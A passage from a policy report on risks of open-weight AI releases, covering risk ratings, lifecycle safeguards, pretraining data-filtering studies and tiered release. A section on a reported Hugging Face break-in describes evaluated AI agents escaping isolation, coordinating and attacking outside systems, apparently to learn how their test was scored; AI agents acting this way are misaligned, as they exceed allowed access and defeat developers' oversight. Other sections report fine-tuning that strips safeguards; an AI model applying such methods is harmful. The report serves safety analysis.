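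Developer control still has some value against attackers. OpenAI told NTIA in 2024 that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models, and that it could not have done so if the weights had been public. NTIA also concluded from the case that hostile states may use closed models even when open ones are available. Even so, as developers get better at detecting and removing attackers, an open model adds more risk, because attackers who lose access to closed models can still use it.

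### The Hugging Face break-in

Brammer's ratings also assume that developers can control the models they keep. Her low ratings up to Level 3 for compliance failure and for taking the human out of the loop depend on this.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

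The developer lost control of its AI during the kind of testing meant to reveal dangers before a release. Brammer had no documented case of AI acting without human control in 2023, and the break-in is one. It makes a low risk rating for closed models hard to defend when those models can act as agents.

The incident does not show that open release is safer. An open model with the same abilities could fail in the same way on many machines, under operators with fewer safeguards, and nobody could shut down every copy. Because the incident raises the estimated risk of both open and closed release, it doesn't establish how large the difference is. It does show that developers who keep the weights private still need to contain the model during tests.

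## Reducing misuse when model weights are public

After publishing Brammer's ratings, IST decided that policymakers also needed ways to reduce the risks. Kangeter's June 2024 lifecycle report, the project's second phase, suggests some ways to reduce the risk of malicious use.

Five principles guide the choice of measures: balance innovation with caution, share responsibility among everyone involved, keep models accurate, regulate only in ways that are technically feasible, and keep reviewing the rules. Most are too broad to settle an argument. The accuracy principle is more specific because it rejects censoring or altering facts to make a model's answers more agreeable.

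### Upstream remedies for downstream risks

Fraud is a downstream risk, but developers can address it upstream, during development and training, when they decide what a model learns and how it responds. If testers find that a model will readily imitate a named executive, the developer can retrain it before any fraudster has access. Downstream remedies come later, when the developer releases the model, other people fine-tune it or build products on it, and the public uses those products.

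Kangeter divides a model's life into seven stages and proposes measures for each:

1. **Data collection.** Large labs would disclose where their training data came from and remove suspicious or corrupted data before training.
2. **Architecture.** Leading labs would have to meet security standards that protect closed models from theft. Grants would reward organisations that share what they know about secure development.
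3. **Training and evaluation.** Developers would use red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and would pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Deployment.** Developers would monitor the model for misuse, with automatic alerts.
5. **Application.** High-risk products built on the model would need human oversight. Developers and app stores could forbid some kinds of product altogether.
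6. **User interaction.** Prosecutors would charge people who commit crimes with AI under existing law, without waiting for new legislation.
7. **Monitoring and maintenance.** The public would have confidential and well-advertised ways to report suspected fraud.

Kangeter does not rank these measures or quantify their effect, so a government that can afford only two or three gets little help in choosing. Some also fit their stage poorly, such as security standards and grants, which don't change a model's architecture. He advises against redundant measures but lists legal protection for whistleblowers at three stages in nearly the same words.

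Brammer's central claim about openness is that efforts to reduce misuse of open models should move to earlier stages of development, because limits on use weaken once people can download a model. These efforts include responsible data collection, red teaming before release, and transparency about how developers build their models.

### A fraud case at each stage

One of Kangeter's examples is a finance worker at a multinational firm who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation) of the company's chief financial officer. The table follows this case through Kangeter's seven stages, which he does not do himself. It lists one of his measures from each stage, for a model that can imitate faces or voices.

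| Stage | Measure | Model behind an API | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Disclose data sources | Survives, but does little against this fraud | The same |
| Architecture | Security against theft | Keeps the model under the developer's control | No use, since the weights are public |
| Training and evaluation | Red teaming | The developer can fix flaws before or after release | Fixes reach every copy only if they come before release |
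| Deployment | Monitoring for misuse | The developer can spot a fraudster and cut off access | The developer cannot see private copies |
| Application | Limits on permitted products | The developer can enforce them | A licence may forbid fraud, but fraudsters can ignore it |
| User interaction | Prosecution | Possible, with the developer's records as evidence | Possible, without those records |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Public reporting of fraud | Police, banks and the developer can all act | Police and banks can act |

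Prosecution and public reporting survive release best because they do not depend on the developer. Neither would necessarily have stopped the payment.

One of the main things a developer loses by publishing a model's weights is the ability to withdraw a faulty model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an update to GPT-4o in April, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

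Public weights also make labelling less reliable. A company that runs an API can add a hidden watermark to every video or recording its model produces. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that someone with the weights can run the model without the watermarking step. Building the watermark into the weights doesn't solve this, because fine-tuning can remove it.

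Better training data would do little to prevent voice-cloning fraud. A fraudster can supply a recording of the executive, and imitating a voice takes the same ability whether the user is a criminal or a studio dubbing an actor who has agreed to it, so the developer has no distinct dangerous knowledge to leave out. The firm's payment rules might do more, because calling the executive back on a known number works against any model, open or closed.

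### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Kangeter's advice depends on work done before a model's release remaining effective afterward. Safety training often does not last, as the cheap experiment on Llama 2 in Brammer's report showed. It mostly teaches a model to refuse requests and does not remove the information the model has learned. Researchers have since tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learns dangerous material.

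In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on ordinary data. Before training the others, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In one version, an AI classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. The two-step filter needed less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

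The team tested the models with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one, and no better than chance on a version of the test in which a model could not compare the possible answers. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the missing kind of material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times better than safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

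A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods work better together. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text. The models were also far weaker than the leading ones, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

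### The price of undoing a filter

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. They expect the data to be the harder part for an attacker, and note that the fairly harmless dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Computing power is a much smaller obstacle. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data.

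Maiwald and colleagues trained models to learn patterns in proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering made them worse at tasks involving viruses, with a greater effect on larger models, and barely affected other tasks. But most of the missing sequences are public, and fine-tuning on them restored the largest model's performance for at most about $80 of computing time. They conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the model or the dangerous data may also be necessary.

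Even making safeguards much harder to remove would protect the public less than it seems to, because only one person has to succeed. As Tse and colleagues warn, a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. People without that skill can then download it. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

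Researchers are trying to make open models harder to misuse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the most capable open models are far larger than any in these experiments.

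Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to data filtering. They removed medical documents from the training data and, after every 50 steps of normal training, took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2 million tokens is only about as much text as fifteen or twenty novels. The 2.09 million figure is not comparable with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured recovery by answers to test questions.

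How well a safeguard works depends as much on the kind of misuse as on the method. In their review of the research, Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data works best for whole fields of science or engineering. It does not durably protect against simpler behaviour, such as producing toxic text, and it is unclear whether it can separate closely related abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems. One attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers also publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why some succeed and others fail, which supports Kangeter's call for transparency.

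The research therefore supports shifting effort to earlier stages of development much more strongly for biological weapons than for impersonation fraud. Kangeter proposed removing corrupted or malicious data. These filters go further by removing accurate science that someone might misuse.

### Openness as a way to improve safety

In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue that openness can make AI safer. Their paper came out of a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. They want many groups, in different countries and languages, to be able to examine models and build protections suited to their own needs.

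Some of their reasons are practical. Researchers who have the weights can study how a model works inside. Some standard measures of a safety filter's accuracy need probability scores that some closed services don't provide. A company that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that an unexpected update will disrupt its safeguards.

The filtering research partly supports this. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study the internals of a network that lacks the filtered knowledge, which an API would not have allowed. But they withheld the documents they had removed, and Maiwald and colleagues released neither their weights nor their fine-tuning code, for fear of helping someone undo the protection.

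Open safety tools mainly help people who want to use them. A start-up can add a free filter to an open model and prevent much accidental harm, but a fraudster will leave the filter out. François and colleagues also report a shortage of safety tests for languages other than English and for models that handle images or sound, including the kind used in the $25 million theft. Several co-authors worked for companies that publish or host open models, among them Meta, Mistral AI and Hugging Face.

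### Releasing models in tiers

Another approach is to decide model by model whether to release the weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that a developer should open an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that it can manage the risks. Less dangerous models could be fully open, while others would stay restricted. The three, who work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want these decisions to rest on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or commercial pressure.

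Tse and colleagues have since worked out such a system in more detail for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights, provided that the risk is acceptable even after someone has maliciously fine-tuned the model.
- **Yellow:** the developer releases the model in stages, or only to approved users.
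- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

The condition on green models requires more testing before release. Ordinary red teaming examines the model as the developer built it, but under this framework developers also have to try to break their own safeguards by fine-tuning the model, and judge it by the most dangerous version they can produce. An ability that is acceptable behind an API may therefore be too dangerous to release with public weights.

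Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, wider access and an API followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Developers might eventually be able to publish a model without its dangerous knowledge. Researchers have trained small models that keep this knowledge in a separate part, so that the developer can remove it from the public version and give trusted users the whole model.

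Safety is hard to demonstrate. Tse and colleagues concede that current tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are, and their thresholds depend on an overall judgement instead of a fixed score. The developer makes that judgement about its own product, often under pressure to release it. Özcan and colleagues also found no common standard for such decisions in 2025, so one company could do minimal testing and publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release.
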